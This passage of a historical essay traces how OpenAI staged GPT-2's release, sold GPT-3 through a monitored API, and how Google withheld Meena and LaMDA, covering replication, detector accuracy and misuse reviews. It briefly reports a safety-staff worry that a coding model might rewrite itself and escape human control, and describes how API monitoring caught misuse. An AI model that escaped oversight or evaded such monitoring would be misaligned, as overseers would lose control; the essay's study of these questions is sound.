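In May OpenAI listed what it had considered before the second release: how easily people could get coherent text from each version, how much human help this took, whether anyone was misusing the smallest version, how much demand there was for good uses, and what outside experts advised. It had also estimated when other groups would publish their own models, and concluded that many of them could already train one as capable as the 355-million-parameter version.

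This last consideration always favours release in the end, because other groups become more capable every month regardless of what a lab learns about the harm its own model might do. If enough of them catch up, the lab can conclude that releasing a harmful model makes little difference.

By August, OpenAI planned to release the full model within a few months by default. It said that a research partner's findings or misuse of the 774-million-parameter version could change the plan, but it did not say how serious either would have to be. In the same post, it reported that people found machine-written news convincing and that this made it more cautious about releasing language models, even as it released a model twice the size of the last one.

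### What OpenAI learned by waiting

Four outside research organisations studied the larger versions of GPT-2 before their public release. At Cornell University, Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain asked people whether they found news articles credible. In one group, 72% found GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real articles from the *New York Times*. A person had generated the samples and chosen which ones to show, much as a propagandist would, so the result measures the credibility of GPT-2's output after human selection.

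The Cornell researchers also had people score the credibility of text from three of the versions out of 10:

| Version | Credibility score |
|---|---|
| 355 million weights | 6.07 |
| 774 million | 6.72 |
| 1.5 billion | 6.91 |

Going from 355 to 774 million weights raised the credibility score by 0.65, while going from there to 1.5 billion added only 0.19. In November OpenAI cited this small last gain as a reason to release the full model. The reasoning is fair but incomplete. A model almost as credible was already public, but someone producing spam in bulk also cares how many attempts it takes to get a usable text, which a credibility score does not measure.

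Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies tested whether extremists could adapt GPT-2. They retrained copies of it on white supremacist, Marxist, jihadist and anarchist material, and the copies wrote propaganda for each ideology. To find out whether anyone was attempting such misuse, OpenAI monitored public forums where people discussed misinformation and online crime.

OpenAI reported in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019) that it had found people discussing how to misuse GPT-2 but nobody doing it. These people showed little technical understanding, and most had lost interest by May. OpenAI thought press coverage had drawn them to the subject. In November it still had "no strong evidence of misuse", but acknowledged that it could not know of every threat. Its monitoring was most likely to catch careless amateurs. A government's propaganda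 office would not discuss its plans on a public forum, and could have trained its own model.

The work on detection was more discouraging. OpenAI's best detector recognised text from the full model about 95% of the time, but OpenAI thought a detector would need to be right between 99.9% and 99.99% of the time to be useful on its own. To see why, suppose that 100 of every 10,000 articles on a website are machine-written, and that the detector is right about 95% of articles of either kind. It catches 95 of the machine-written articles but wrongly flags 495 of the 9,900 written by people, so about five in six of its flags are wrong. At 99.9% accuracy, it would wrongly flag about 10.

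OpenAI released its detector with the full model, although this also let anyone who wanted to avoid detection practise against it. By November, after months of waiting, OpenAI had better measurements of the risks but no working defence against them. Readers still found the text credible, extremists could still adapt the model, and no detector was good enough.

Outsiders could do some of this research without the weights. In May OpenAI published about 250,000 samples from each version, which was enough for people to start building detectors. Cornell and Middlebury could also have run their studies after a full release, but their findings would have come too late to stop it.

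### Who else could build one

Connor Leahy, an undergraduate in Munich, came close to ending the delay in June. His *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* (2019) announced that he had trained a model of GPT-2's full size and would publish it on 1 July unless someone gave him a convincing reason not to. He had no research budget, but Google lent him its specialised chips through a programme for researchers, and the staff usually agreed when he asked for more. He spent about 200 hours and €600 to €800 of his own money.

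Leahy then decided to keep the model private. With OpenAI's help, he had also learned that it was much weaker than GPT-2. Leahy's *Addendum* compares the two models on perplexity, which measures how uncertain a model is about the next word, so a lower score is better. On one standard test, GPT-2 scored 8.6, roughly as if it were choosing among nine equally likely words, while Leahy's model scored 109. He had matched GPT-2's size and hardware, but small differences in training had made his model perform much worse.

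He doubted that his model was even as dangerous as the smallest GPT-2, which anyone could download. He still held it back, partly because somebody might use it as a shortcut to a better model and partly because releasing it would have undermined the argument he was now making for restraint. His decision did little to protect the public, but it shows that a person with no employer, investors or customers to answer to could be persuaded to wait.

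On 22 August, two master's students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, published the weights of OpenGPT-2, their full-size copy of GPT-2. It scored about as well as the original on most of the tests they ran. *OpenGPT-2*, by Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues, values the computing at about $50,000 at commercial prices, though Google had again provided it free. Neither student had worked on language models before. According to Analytics India Magazine's *OpenAI’s Strategy Questioned As Grad Students Recreate The Infamous GPT-2*, they said they wanted to show that people outside rich, elite labs could do such work.

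The students argued for publishing on safety grounds. They said that if two beginners could copy GPT-2, many other people could too, and that the best tools for spotting machine-written text were themselves large language models. The second point came from Grover, a model that researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI had built to write and detect fake news. Grover recognised its own articles 92% of the time, compared with 73% for the best other detector.

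The Grover team at first followed OpenAI's example and withheld its largest version, which was about as big as GPT-2. However, it published its training code, which Gokaslan and Cohen adapted to make OpenGPT-2. OpenAI had kept its own training code private, so the students got much of what they were missing from a team that broadly agreed with OpenAI about caution. Google also provided the free computing used to train both copies, even though it had a policy of reviewing its own research for potential abuse before publishing.

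Companies with more money were training models larger than GPT-2. OpenAI noted that the chipmaker Nvidia had trained a version with 8.3 billion weights in August. In September the software company Salesforce released CTRL, a model slightly larger than GPT-2, along with its weights. When OpenAI released the full GPT-2 in November, it acknowledged that larger models were already public and said it was completing its plan to give the field an example of a whole staged release.

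### How a rival shortens a delay

Withholding a model keeps its capability from the public only until the lab releases it or somebody else publishes an equivalent. OpenAI waited 38 weeks, but the Brown students published their equivalent, OpenGPT-2, after 27. Keeping the weights private for the last 11 weeks protected very little, because anyone who wanted a model of that size could download OpenGPT-2.

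Even the 27-week delay is measured against a full release in February. If OpenAI had instead said nothing about the model, the students would have had no paper to follow and no refusal to object to, and might never have tried to copy it.

What a lab can plan to do before releasing a model therefore depends on when it expects a rival to publish an equivalent one. If it expects that within a month, it can warn the companies most likely to suffer from misuse, but it cannot run a long study and act on the result. With a year, it can do both. But the lab has to guess the date, and the guess will be wrong if even one rival publishes earlier.

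Suppose a rival group has a hypothetical 10% chance of publishing in any given month. The chance that it will still be holding back after six months is about 53%. If five such groups decide independently, the chance that all of them will still be holding back is about 4%. By August, OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had reproduced GPT-2.

However, those groups were influenced by what other labs did, which helped OpenAI. The start-up Hugging Face decided in May not to release a large GPT-2 model, and AI21 Labs released only a small version of its own text generator. These groups had what Askell and colleagues called low exposure, because few of them would lose money by waiting. OpenAI had also gone first and explained its reasons, which made it easier to trust. Its restraint led several others to hold back, and the delay would probably have been shorter if they had not.

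But OpenAI could talk only to the groups it knew about. It found these conversations awkward because they meant discussing unreleased systems with competitors, and it often didn't know whom to approach. On 20 August it wrote that nobody had yet publicly released a model of GPT-2's full size. Gokaslan and colleagues at Brown released one two days later. They had tried several times to reach GPT-2's creators with technical questions and had failed. OpenAI had helped Leahy evaluate his model, and he withheld it, but OpenAI apparently missed its chance to have the same conversation with the Brown group before they published.

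### Was it a publicity stunt?

Academic researchers mostly disliked the decision. A day after the announcement, Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2*, summed up their complaints that GPT-2 was nothing special and that OpenAI had held it back to attract media attention. The machine-learning researcher Zachary Lipton made a similar charge. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute, was kinder, since his own researchers had copied the approach. He told MIT Technology Review that he applauded the intention but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted".

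Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, replied that the field would one day need examples of how to handle high-stakes research, and that OpenAI had to create them because none existed. If OpenAI had delayed the release in secret and quietly asked a few partners to study the model, Hugging Face and the Allen Institute would have had no example to follow.

Clark's answer explains why the decision had to be public, but not why it needed so much press coverage. OpenAI gained from the attention, since its announcement ended with an invitation to apply for jobs and it was about to introduce a company for investors. This timing does not prove that OpenAI exaggerated the danger, because a lab can sincerely fear misuse and still welcome the coverage. If OpenAI was right that press reports led people on the forums to discuss misuse, the publicity also had a drawback.

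### Did it hold back other researchers?

Because OpenAI withheld the full model, only four outside partners could check OpenAI's results or study the model's faults. OpenAI chose those partners, so it had a say in which criticisms were made. The Brown students had to reconstruct the training data from a short description and could not tell whether they had cleaned it the same way OpenAI had. Whittlestone and Ovadya raised the wider worry that a few rich labs would gain disproportionate control over AI if they stopped sharing.

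OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-2's full weights is easier to defend than its decision to withhold the training data. Nine months is a short interruption to a research field, and OpenAI gave everyone the smaller versions and a large collection of text generated by the full model. It released the full weights in November but only ever published part of the training text. Researchers turned to the students' substitute, OpenWebText, and four years later they were still downloading it nearly 500,000 times a month, according to Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students* (2023).

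### Did OpenAI exaggerate the danger?

Some critics compared GPT-2 to Photoshop, which lets anyone fake a picture but has not ruined society. One of them, quoted in Wikipedia's *GPT 2*, argued that society coped "precisely because everyone knows about Photoshop". On this view, people learn to distrust fakes by living with the tools that make them, so a lab that withholds a tool delays that learning.

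The comparison to faked photographs is a good argument against keeping a model secret permanently, but OpenAI planned only to delay the release, and meanwhile showed the public what the model could write. Faking a photograph in 2019 also took a person some time, whereas a language model can write thousands of different messages unattended, and OpenAI was mainly worried about that volume.

Critics of the delay were more accurate about GPT-2 itself. Nobody found a serious case of misuse during the nine-month delay, and half of the model's attempts were poor even on familiar subjects. The better argument for the delay concerned later models, but the critics could answer that raising the alarm over a weak model would make people less likely to listen when a lab had a dangerous one.

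### The argument over publication norms

Some people value openness for its own sake, but Whittlestone and Ovadya suggested that most of the disagreement between the two sides came from different beliefs about how much harm misuse would do compared with secrecy, whether holding a result back would work if another group was going to publish it anyway, and how soon much more dangerous systems would arrive. A researcher could think GPT-2 harmless and the delay ineffective, and still support the delay as practice for a system that might be five years away.

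Whittlestone and Ovadya pointed out that biology and computer security already had institutions for such decisions. Specialist bodies classify microorganisms by risk, and people who find software flaws can report them through an established process. AI labs decided for themselves. Whittlestone and Ovadya thought a recognised process would stop labs from citing misuse "as an excuse for simply keeping research advances to themselves". That was a real possibility at OpenAI, where Karpathy had complained a year before GPT-2 that publishing might be helping Google for free.

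In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020), Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe, both at Oxford, asked when publication helps attackers more than defenders. Dafoe had commented on a draft of OpenAI's GPT-2 announcement. The paper warned AI researchers against borrowing the habits of computer security, where disclosing a flaw usually helps defenders. Once a software company knows about a flaw, it can write a patch and send it to every user. But many harmful uses of AI exploit people's trust or weaknesses in institutions, which nobody can fix that quickly.

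By their reasoning, publication favours attackers when they can use the knowledge and could not easily have obtained it elsewhere, and when defenders have no effective remedy or cannot spread one quickly. In GPT-2's case, defenders had no good remedy because detectors were too inaccurate to rely on, which supported withholding the model. But capable attackers could have built their own, so withholding it mainly stopped less capable ones.

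The Partnership on AI, an association of companies, universities and campaign groups, discussed GPT-2 with OpenAI over dinner in spring 2019 and later began a project on publication norms. Its guidance, *Managing the Risks of AI Research* (2021), recommended that researchers disclose more about the possible consequences of their work and treat discussing them as normal. It also recommended that research leaders review risks earlier and praise staff who spot them, and that conferences consider consequences in peer review and set up a separate process for risky papers.

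All of this was voluntary and mostly concerned reviewing papers. It would have helped a lab notice a danger, but it did little about OpenAI's main difficulty in 2019, which was that waiting could not stop another group from publishing.

### How it looked five years later

Financial pressure did not visibly speed up OpenAI's release of GPT-2. Microsoft invested $1 billion in July 2019, between the second and third releases, and OpenAI still published its next report at the six-month mark, as it had promised in February. It then released the full model for free. OpenAI had lost some goodwill among researchers by waiting, but no sales, and it was freer to make that choice than it would be a year later, when it began selling access to GPT-3.

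The delay's protection was also bound to shrink as computing became cheaper. In 2024 Karpathy trained a copy of GPT-2 in 24 hours for $672, according to Tom's Hardware's *Former Tesla AI Director reproduces GPT-2 in 24 hours for only $672*. Five years earlier, Gokaslan and Cohen had estimated the cost of the same job at about 75 times as much. Leahy had changed course by 2020, when he helped found EleutherAI, whose volunteers built models to release openly.

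Clark, who had left OpenAI to help found Anthropic, reconsidered the decision in a 2024 essay that Willison (2024) summarised. He still believed the harms OpenAI had predicted were real, but he compared forecasting them to betting on a market, where an investor can be right about what will happen and still go broke by being wrong about when. He thought it was a serious problem to justify current policy with risks that are only imagined, and he warned that governments rarely give back powers they gain.

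He stood by one recommendation from 2019, that governments should monitor the spread and effects of such systems more systematically. OpenAI could have used such monitoring at the time, when it was guessing how many groups were close to copying GPT-2. A public body that tracked who was training large models might have told it about the two students at Brown.

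## What changed when OpenAI began to sell GPT-3?

OpenAI gave away the full GPT-2 in November 2019, but it never released the weights of GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger. It published a paper on GPT-3 on 28 May 2020, and two weeks later it invited customers to apply for access through an API.

GPT-3 was also easier to sell. Users usually had to retrain GPT-2 on many examples to make it do a particular job well. GPT-3 could often pick up a task from a few examples typed into the request, so a company with no machine-learning staff could use it to summarise documents, answer questions or write simple code. Dario Amodei, OpenAI's vice president of research, led the project. It used 50–60% of the company's compute and cost tens of millions of dollars, according to Big Technology's *The Making of Dario Amodei* (2025).

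### Revenue, cost and control

In a Q&A attached to its API announcement, OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons for selling access instead of publishing the weights. First, sales would help pay for its research, safety and policy work. Second, the models were so expensive to run that few organisations could use them without help. Third, selling access would let OpenAI respond to misuse, because it could not change who had access to a model once it was published.

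GPT-3 was expensive to run. A computer has to hold all of a model's weights in memory to use it at a reasonable speed. At two bytes per weight, the full GPT-2 needs about 3 gigabytes, which fits on a gaming graphics card. GPT-3 needs 350 gigabytes, or at least eleven of the 32-gigabyte chips that data centres used at the time. OpenAI argued that publishing such a model would mostly benefit large companies.

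The cost of running GPT-3 is a good reason to offer a service, but a weak one for withholding the weights, because OpenAI could have offered the service and released the weights too. Cloud companies could then have run GPT-3 for small businesses, perhaps more cheaply than OpenAI. That would have hurt OpenAI's sales, so the cost of running the model explains why OpenAI withheld the weights only if it also wanted the revenue.

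The argument about misuse doesn't depend on revenue. OpenAI made it at the launch, when VentureBeat's *OpenAI launches an API to commercialize its research* quoted it. OpenAI later told a US government agency that GPT-3 needed a new decision about release because it was much more capable than GPT-2. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute soon found evidence for the concern about misuse. They had needed to retrain GPT-2 to make it write extremist propaganda, but GPT-3 needed only a few examples in the prompt.

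Safety and revenue were both reasons to keep the weights private, so the decision doesn't show which mattered more. OpenAI may also have had a contractual reason that it left out of its published answers. Its 2019 agreement with Microsoft barred it from making one model open source for a year. Microsoft licensed GPT-3 on 22 September 2020, four days after OpenAI last updated those answers. If GPT-3 was the model in the agreement, OpenAI was not free to make it open source at that point, whatever it thought about misuse.

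### Who could use it, and for what

The API began as a free two-month private beta, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI to sell its headline-grabbing text generator as an API* (2020). Early users included Reddit, the search company Algolia and the study-app company Quizlet. Others applied and waited for access, and by late September OpenAI had received tens of thousands of applications.

Customers who had access to GPT-3 still needed OpenAI to review their plans before they could offer the public a product built on it. OpenAI asked who would use the product, how risky it was and what the customer would do about misuse. It also asked how open-ended the product was, because a tool that writes whatever its users ask for is easier to abuse than one that only summarises invoices. Customers could reduce the risk by having a person check the output, limiting its length or subject, or monitoring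 users.

| Control | Autumn 2020 | November 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Opening an account | OpenAI approves each applicant from a waiting list | Anyone in a supported country can sign up |
| Launching a product | OpenAI reviews it first | OpenAI still reviews it first |
| Harmful uses such as spam, harassment and fake grassroots campaigns | OpenAI ends access | OpenAI ends access |
| Filtering harmful text | OpenAI is building tools | Developers get a free filter |

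These checks took a lot of work. If a reviewer spent half an hour on each of 20,000 applications, the job would take 10,000 hours, or about five years for one full-time employee. In March 2021 OpenAI said that GPT-3 was producing an average of 4.5 billion words a day for more than 300 applications. Reading all of that at 250 words a minute would have taken 37,500 people working eight hours a day, so OpenAI needed software to find misuse and money to build and run it.

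OpenAI removed the waiting list on 18 November 2021 and said that its progress on safety had made this possible, citing the filter and new models that followed instructions better. This explanation is believable because OpenAI kept its review of finished products. The waiting list had mostly limited how many people used GPT-3 while OpenAI learned what they did with it.

OpenAI also had a commercial reason to widen access. AI21 had launched a competing service three months earlier, so developers on OpenAI's waiting list could use that instead. The timing makes it plausible that AI21 influenced the decision, but no public document shows that it did.

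### Staff who objected

The journalist Karen Hao describes opposition to the API inside OpenAI in her 2025 book, *Empire of AI*. According to SuperSummary's study guide to the book, safety staff worried that GPT-3 was good at writing code, and that a program able to write effective code might one day rewrite itself and escape human control. OpenAI launched the API anyway, and its leaders largely overruled the safety team's later requests for tighter controls.

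GPT-3 could not have rewritten itself in 2020. It wrote short pieces of code and had no access to its own weights, and the API did not give users access to them either. The objection makes more sense as a worry about later models and the habits OpenAI was forming, much like OpenAI's own argument for delaying GPT-2.

The people who objected to the launch did not oppose building large models. According to Hao, Amodei had argued that OpenAI should scale up its language models as fast as possible but delay releasing them, to gain a longer lead over other labs. The race model of Armstrong and colleagues supports his view that a long lead is valuable, but a lab loses part of its lead when rivals learn what works. Rivals learned this from both the API and the GPT-3 paper, which Amodei's own team wrote.

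It is harder to establish whether fear of a Google launch led OpenAI to release the API sooner. OpenAI named no rival when it announced the service. Hao reports that Google's researchers were shocked that OpenAI had beaten them with the Transformer, Google's own invention, so Google was probably not about to launch anything similar. But people at OpenAI could not be sure of that in June 2020, so fear of a launch could still have hurried them, even if it was mistaken.

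### Why Amodei and his colleagues left

Six months after the API launch, Amodei, his sister Daniela, the policy director Jack Clark and several others left to found Anthropic. OpenAI (2020) announced Amodei's departure on 29 December and said that he and a handful of colleagues planned a project that would "probably focus less on product development and more on research". Sam Altman said he looked forward to working with them for years.

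In the same announcement, OpenAI put Mira Murati, who had led the launch of the API, in charge of research, product and partnerships. Altman said that making AI safer was a key part of her new job. OpenAI presented the appointment as a way to bring research, products and safety closer together. It also gave the executive responsible for selling the models authority over research.

Keach Hagey and Berber Jin gave a much less friendly account in a 2026 *Wall Street Journal* article, which To Vima republished. They interviewed current and former employees of both companies and people close to the leaders, and traced the split largely to power, credit and old grievances. Amodei had refused to let Greg Brockman join the language-model project. He felt that Altman played down his contribution, and he was angry to learn that Altman and Brockman were meeting Barack Obama without him.

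In early 2020, Altman accused Dario and Daniela Amodei of encouraging colleagues to send the board negative feedback about him. They denied it. The executive he had named as his source also denied it, and Altman then denied having named her. Altman remembers accusing the Amodeis only of "political behavior", according to a *New Yorker* report quoted in TheZvi's *OpenAI #16*. By March, the executives were fighting over written reviews of one another. All this happened before OpenAI launched the API, so selling GPT-3 cannot have started the quarrel.

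Hao puts more weight on beliefs about danger. In *Gods and Demons* (2025), a chapter of her book, she writes that Amodei and his co-founders took the possibility of AI devastating civilisation much more seriously than Altman did, and so saw his lack of openness about the Microsoft deal as a threat to humanity as well as bad management. She also reports that Amodei and others complained to individual board members about Altman's handling of the deal and the GPT-3 launch. They said he let dissenters believe they had a say until it was too late to change course.

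Part of the complaint about Microsoft concerns the Charter's promise to step aside for a safety-minded rival. Amodei's notes show that he pushed for this promise. According to Tech Brew's summary of the *New Yorker*'s findings, protecting it was his top safety demand in the 2019 investment. He learned of Microsoft's veto over mergers only as the deal closed.

Amodei's own explanation is mostly about trust. He told Big Technology that a company's leaders have to be sincere and honest, and that otherwise "you're just contributing to something bad". He also said training the models had not given him control over when OpenAI released them or how it deployed them. Clark said the group spent half its time trying to convince others of its views. OpenAI replied that its decisions on partnerships, releases and funding had since become standard across the industry, including at Anthropic.

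These accounts disagree most about whether selling GPT-3 was a reason to leave. Fortune reported that the founders left partly because OpenAI was putting too much emphasis on commercial products. In a 2024 interview, published in Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Dario Amodei*, Amodei denied that he had left over the Microsoft deal or commercialisation. He said that he had helped to commercialise GPT-3 himself and that the disagreement was about how to do it.

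In his last weeks at OpenAI, Amodei wrote a memo that Hagey and Jin describe in To Vima. He divided AI companies into market companies, which try to improve the world by selling products, and public-good companies, which do safety research and deal with AI's dangers and opportunities. He called OpenAI a market company and thought the best mix was 75% public good and 25% market. So he objected to how commercial OpenAI had become but accepted some selling. He wrote the memo before Anthropic had investors or a reputation to protect, which makes it better evidence of his views than an interview given years later.

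The witnesses all have a stake in how the departures are explained. By 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic were competitors preparing to sell shares to the public, and Anthropic attracted staff and customers partly by presenting itself as the safer company. OpenAI had good reason to describe the departures as a difference over research. But these explanations are compatible. Amodei wanted both more say over safety and releases and more power, and he told Altman that he would stay only if he reported directly to the board. He needed some of that power to have more say over safety and releases at OpenAI.

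Competition also affected when they left. One member of the founders' group told Hao that they were "on a clock" if they wanted to start their own company, because training a leading model would only get more expensive. The cost of compute had pushed OpenAI towards investors, and now it also gave people who thought OpenAI was moving too carelessly a reason to hurry.

### Microsoft's share

OpenAI (2020) announced in September that it had given Microsoft an exclusive licence to use GPT-3 in its own products. Other companies could use the model only through the API. Musk complained publicly that Microsoft had captured OpenAI. At a meeting the next month, Microsoft executives discussed the impression that they were "effectively owning" the lab, and Satya Nadella said they should consider Musk's view.

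Microsoft's licence to GPT-3 weakened the argument that OpenAI kept the weights private to control how people used the model. A small customer needed OpenAI's approval to launch a product, but Microsoft had its own rights to the model and judged for itself when a product was ready. The two companies later set up a joint safety board, but someone at Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 in India without the board's approval, an episode TheZvi treats as confirmed.

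In February 2021, OpenAI and Microsoft were negotiating another investment. Altman wrote to Microsoft that he was happy to move significantly from the proposed terms, and that he wanted "to make you all a bunch of money as quickly as we can". He hoped Microsoft would then be enthusiastic about investing again soon. GeekWire found the email among the exhibits filed in Musk's lawsuit.

Altman's email offered a partner quick profits less than two years after OpenAI had told the public it would focus on research, not commercial products, even if he was flattering an investor during negotiations and Musk's lawyers had every reason to pick this email. The deal, worth up to $2 billion, closed in March 2021. Microsoft did not disclose it until January 2023, so outsiders judging OpenAI's releases in 2021 did not know how much more money OpenAI stood to get from Microsoft.

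Microsoft's GitHub previewed Copilot that June. It suggested lines of code as a programmer typed, using Codex, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained further on public code. A year earlier, OpenAI's safety staff had worried about this ability to generate code, although Hao writes that the work on code generation had begun as a safety project. Nadella saw Copilot as a finished product that showed what OpenAI's models could do, and he began urging other Microsoft teams to use them.

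Copilot's early faults were more ordinary than the ones the safety staff had feared. In August 2021 Hammond Pearce and colleagues at New York University gave it 89 programming tasks, chosen because security mistakes are common in them. About 40% of the 1,689 programs it wrote had a security flaw, though the figure for everyday work would be lower. Microsoft was eager to sell Copilot, but GitHub tested it with a limited group for a year before putting it on general sale in June 2022. The testers were programmers who could use its suggestions in real software.

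Commercial pressure was clearest in 2022, the year of the $100 million revenue goal that Murati described. OpenAI hired more people to sell its models and built up a business serving large companies. GeekWire reports that the Microsoft investment that depended on the goal could be as much as $10 billion. A product delay that put the goal at risk could therefore put the investment at risk too.

### Did selling make OpenAI less careful?

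The text-adventure game AI Dungeon allows a direct comparison between open weights and an API because it used both. In December 2019 its maker, Latitude, launched a version that ran on GPT-2's published weights. Players typed whatever they liked and the model continued the story. OpenAI could not see the text or stop players from using the model to write something vile.

In 2020 Latitude moved its paying players to GPT-3 through the API. In April 2021, OpenAI's new monitoring system showed that some players were getting the game to write sexual stories about children. OpenAI told Latitude to act, and Latitude introduced a filter within weeks. The filter also blocked innocent stories, which angered players. Some of them moved to a new service that ran on openly published models, where OpenAI again had no control.

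OpenAI's controls worked in this case, but only after the game AI Dungeon had run on GPT-3 for about nine months. OpenAI's own guidance described open-ended products of this kind as especially easy to misuse, but OpenAI allowed the game anyway. Under a stricter review, OpenAI would have rejected it and lost a popular early customer. Sales seem to have influenced the decision, though a free research service might have accepted the game too.

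OpenAI needed examples of text to block so that it could build better filters. It hired the contractor Sama, whose workers in Kenya read and labelled violent and sexual text for between $1.46 and $3.74 an hour, according to SuperSummary. Hao interviewed one man whose mental health had suffered badly. OpenAI's revenue paid for this work, but at those wages the workers bore much of the burden of making the service safer.

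Customers also gave OpenAI a reason to develop one safety technique further. Reinforcement learning from human feedback trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. Amodei and others had begun it as safety research, and OpenAI now applied it to requests that customers had sent to GPT-3. People preferred the resulting model's answers to GPT-3's even when it had less than a hundredth as many weights. In January 2022 OpenAI made models trained this way the default. The change helped both safety and sales, because the new models were less likely to write abuse and more useful to paying customers.

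That happens only when the customer notices the harm, a limit that Askell and colleagues pointed out in 2019. A business can tell when a model insults its users, and may cancel its contract. It has no such reason to complain if a model helps a stranger write propaganda, or if the launch prompts other labs to build larger models. OpenAI's review covered propaganda but not the effect on other labs.

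That effect was large. SuperSummary describes a rush of interest in large language models at Google, Facebook and Chinese companies after the launch. The paper would have caused some of it anyway. But tens of thousands of people applied to use the model, and that evidence of demand is more likely to persuade an executive to pay for the computers than a paper showing that the model works.

Selling access left OpenAI better able to act on misuse than publishing the weights would have. It could see what customers were doing and cut them off, and it had money to pay for the monitoring. The stronger objection to the sale is that it gave OpenAI more to lose by holding a model back. In 2019 OpenAI could hold back GPT-2 for nine months without losing revenue. By the end of 2021 it could still drop one customer fairly easily, but withdrawing the whole service would have broken hundreds of other companies'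 products and damaged its standing with Microsoft. OpenAI never had to make that choice in those years, so it is not known whether it would have withdrawn the service.

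## Why did Google keep its chatbots from the public?

When OpenAI began selling GPT-3 in 2020, Google already had a chatbot that could talk about almost anything, but the company had decided not to let the public try it. By the following year, Google had a much larger one, which it also kept private. Some Google employees were wary of chatbots because of an experiment Microsoft had run on Twitter in 2016.

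### Tay

On 23 March 2016 Microsoft released a chatbot called Tay, which wrote in the style of a good-natured young American woman and learned from the people who talked to it. Within hours it was repeating racist and political abuse from users, and then it began producing its own, according to eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants*. Microsoft took Tay down in less than a day, after it called for a race war and suggested that Hitler was right.

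Microsoft blamed a coordinated effort by some users, apologised, and promised to bring Tay back only when it could better anticipate malicious intent. According to Wikipedia's *Tay (chatbot)*, Microsoft accidentally put Tay back on Twitter during a test five days after the apology, and Tay posted about drugs.

Other companies learned from Microsoft's Tay that a chatbot could damage its maker's reputation within hours. *Big Tech was moving cautiously on AI. Then came ChatGPT*, a January 2023 *Washington Post* report carried by the Philadelphia Inquirer, describes the large technology companies as "skittish" since such failures. Users broke Tay on purpose, which also showed how little a trial with friendly users reveals. Google kept its chatbots from the public until 2022 and eventually hired people to attack them before release.

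### The AI Principles

In 2018 Google employees protested against Project Maven, a contract to help the US Defense Department identify objects in drone footage. Google dropped the project and published seven principles for its work on AI. It promised to avoid unfair bias, to test its systems for safety, and to go ahead with a technology only where the likely benefits "substantially exceed the foreseeable risks and downsides". It called the principles "concrete standards" that would govern its research and products.

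Managers could cite the principles to refuse a release, but the principles set no threshold, such as how often a chatbot could insult someone before it was unfit for the public. Parts of the text even favoured release. Google said it would sometimes test technologies in "constrained environments" and monitor them afterwards, which fairly describes a limited demonstration. It also promised to consider whether a technology was unique or generally available. By that standard, a chatbot becomes easier to release once a competitor has released one, much as OpenAI found with GPT-2.

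### Meena

Daniel De Freitas, an engineer at Google's YouTube, started a chatbot as a side project around the time of the principles. Google described it in January 2020 under the name Meena. It had 2.6 billion weights, and its makers had trained it on 40 billion words of public social media conversations. In one exchange it said that cows went to Harvard to study "bovine sciences" and that horses went to "Hayvard".

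In *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot*, Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues (2020) paid people to chat with Meena and judge whether each reply made sense and whether it was specific to the conversation. If someone says "I love tennis", the reply "That's nice" makes sense but would suit dozens of other remarks. They needed the second question because a program that answered only "I don't know" or "ok" made sense 70% of the time. Meena averaged 79% on the two questions, compared with 86% for people and 56% for the best of the older chatbots.

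A cruel or bigoted reply could still get full marks, so the score did not measure whether Meena was safe. The team had removed potentially offensive messages from the training text but did not report how often Meena still wrote something offensive. Google's announcement, *Towards a Conversational Agent that Can Chat About…Anything* (Adiwardana and Luong, 2020), said that the company was not yet offering outsiders a demonstration because of the challenges of safety and bias. It added that Google might publish the weights "in the coming months" to help other researchers, but Google never published them.

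The Meena team had wanted at least a limited release, like that of OpenAI's GPT-2, according to *How Google became cautious of AI and gave Microsoft an opening*, a *Wall Street Journal* report republished by Fox Business. Gaurav Nemade, a product manager on the project until 2020, said Google's leaders refused because Meena did not meet the company's AI Principles on safety and fairness. A Google spokesman said more vaguely that the chatbot had gone through many reviews and Google had held it back for various reasons over the years. Nemade's account matches what Google published at the time, so the leaders very probably did give safety and fairness as their reasons.

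### LaMDA

Noam Shazeer, a co-inventor of the Transformer, joined De Freitas, and the team renamed the project LaMDA. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, presented it at the company's annual conference in May 2021. He played two recorded conversations in which LaMDA answered as the dwarf planet Pluto and as a paper aeroplane. Researchers had prepared them days earlier, after a last-minute demonstration to Pichai. LaMDA was not yet in any product, though Google hoped to use it in its search engine, office software and the Google Assistant, according to 9to5Google.

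*LaMDA* (Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues, 2022) describes the largest version of the model, which had 137 billion weights, about 50 times as many as Meena. For each turn of a conversation, it wrote several possible replies, discarded those it predicted were unsafe and ranked the rest by quality. It could also check a draft with a search tool and a calculator, and rewrite any claim it could not support.

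The team now measured safety directly. Workers held 8,000 conversations with LaMDA and deliberately tried to provoke it in some of them. Other workers then judged each reply against safety goals drawn from the AI Principles. A reply passed only if at least two of three judges found that it violated none of the goals. The team also measured "groundedness", the share of replies making claims about the world that a known source could support.

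Making LaMDA bigger improved its conversation but barely improved its safety. Training it on paid workers' judgements helped much more, but LaMDA still fell far short on both safety and groundedness compared with people who could look things up. Known sources supported only 73.2% of its replies that made factual claims. When LaMDA played Mount Everest in a trial of educational uses, about 30% of its replies to workers contained facts with no known source. Thoppilan and colleagues called their work a recipe for eventually making versions fit for products.

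De Freitas and Shazeer had been asking for a release since 2020, when LaMDA was probably worse than the version in the paper. They wanted Google to let outside researchers use it, build it into the Assistant, and later offer a public demonstration. More than 500 million people used the Assistant each month. Its team tried using LaMDA to answer questions, but executives would not let the public try the chatbot.

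Pichai personally asked the two researchers to stay but did not promise to release their chatbot. They left in late 2021 and founded Character Technologies, whose chatbots play historical figures and invented characters. Shazeer later said they had decided they would "probably have more luck launching stuff as a startup". He had a start-up to promote when he said this, but he had also given up a senior post at Google to act on that belief.

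### The "Stochastic Parrots" paper

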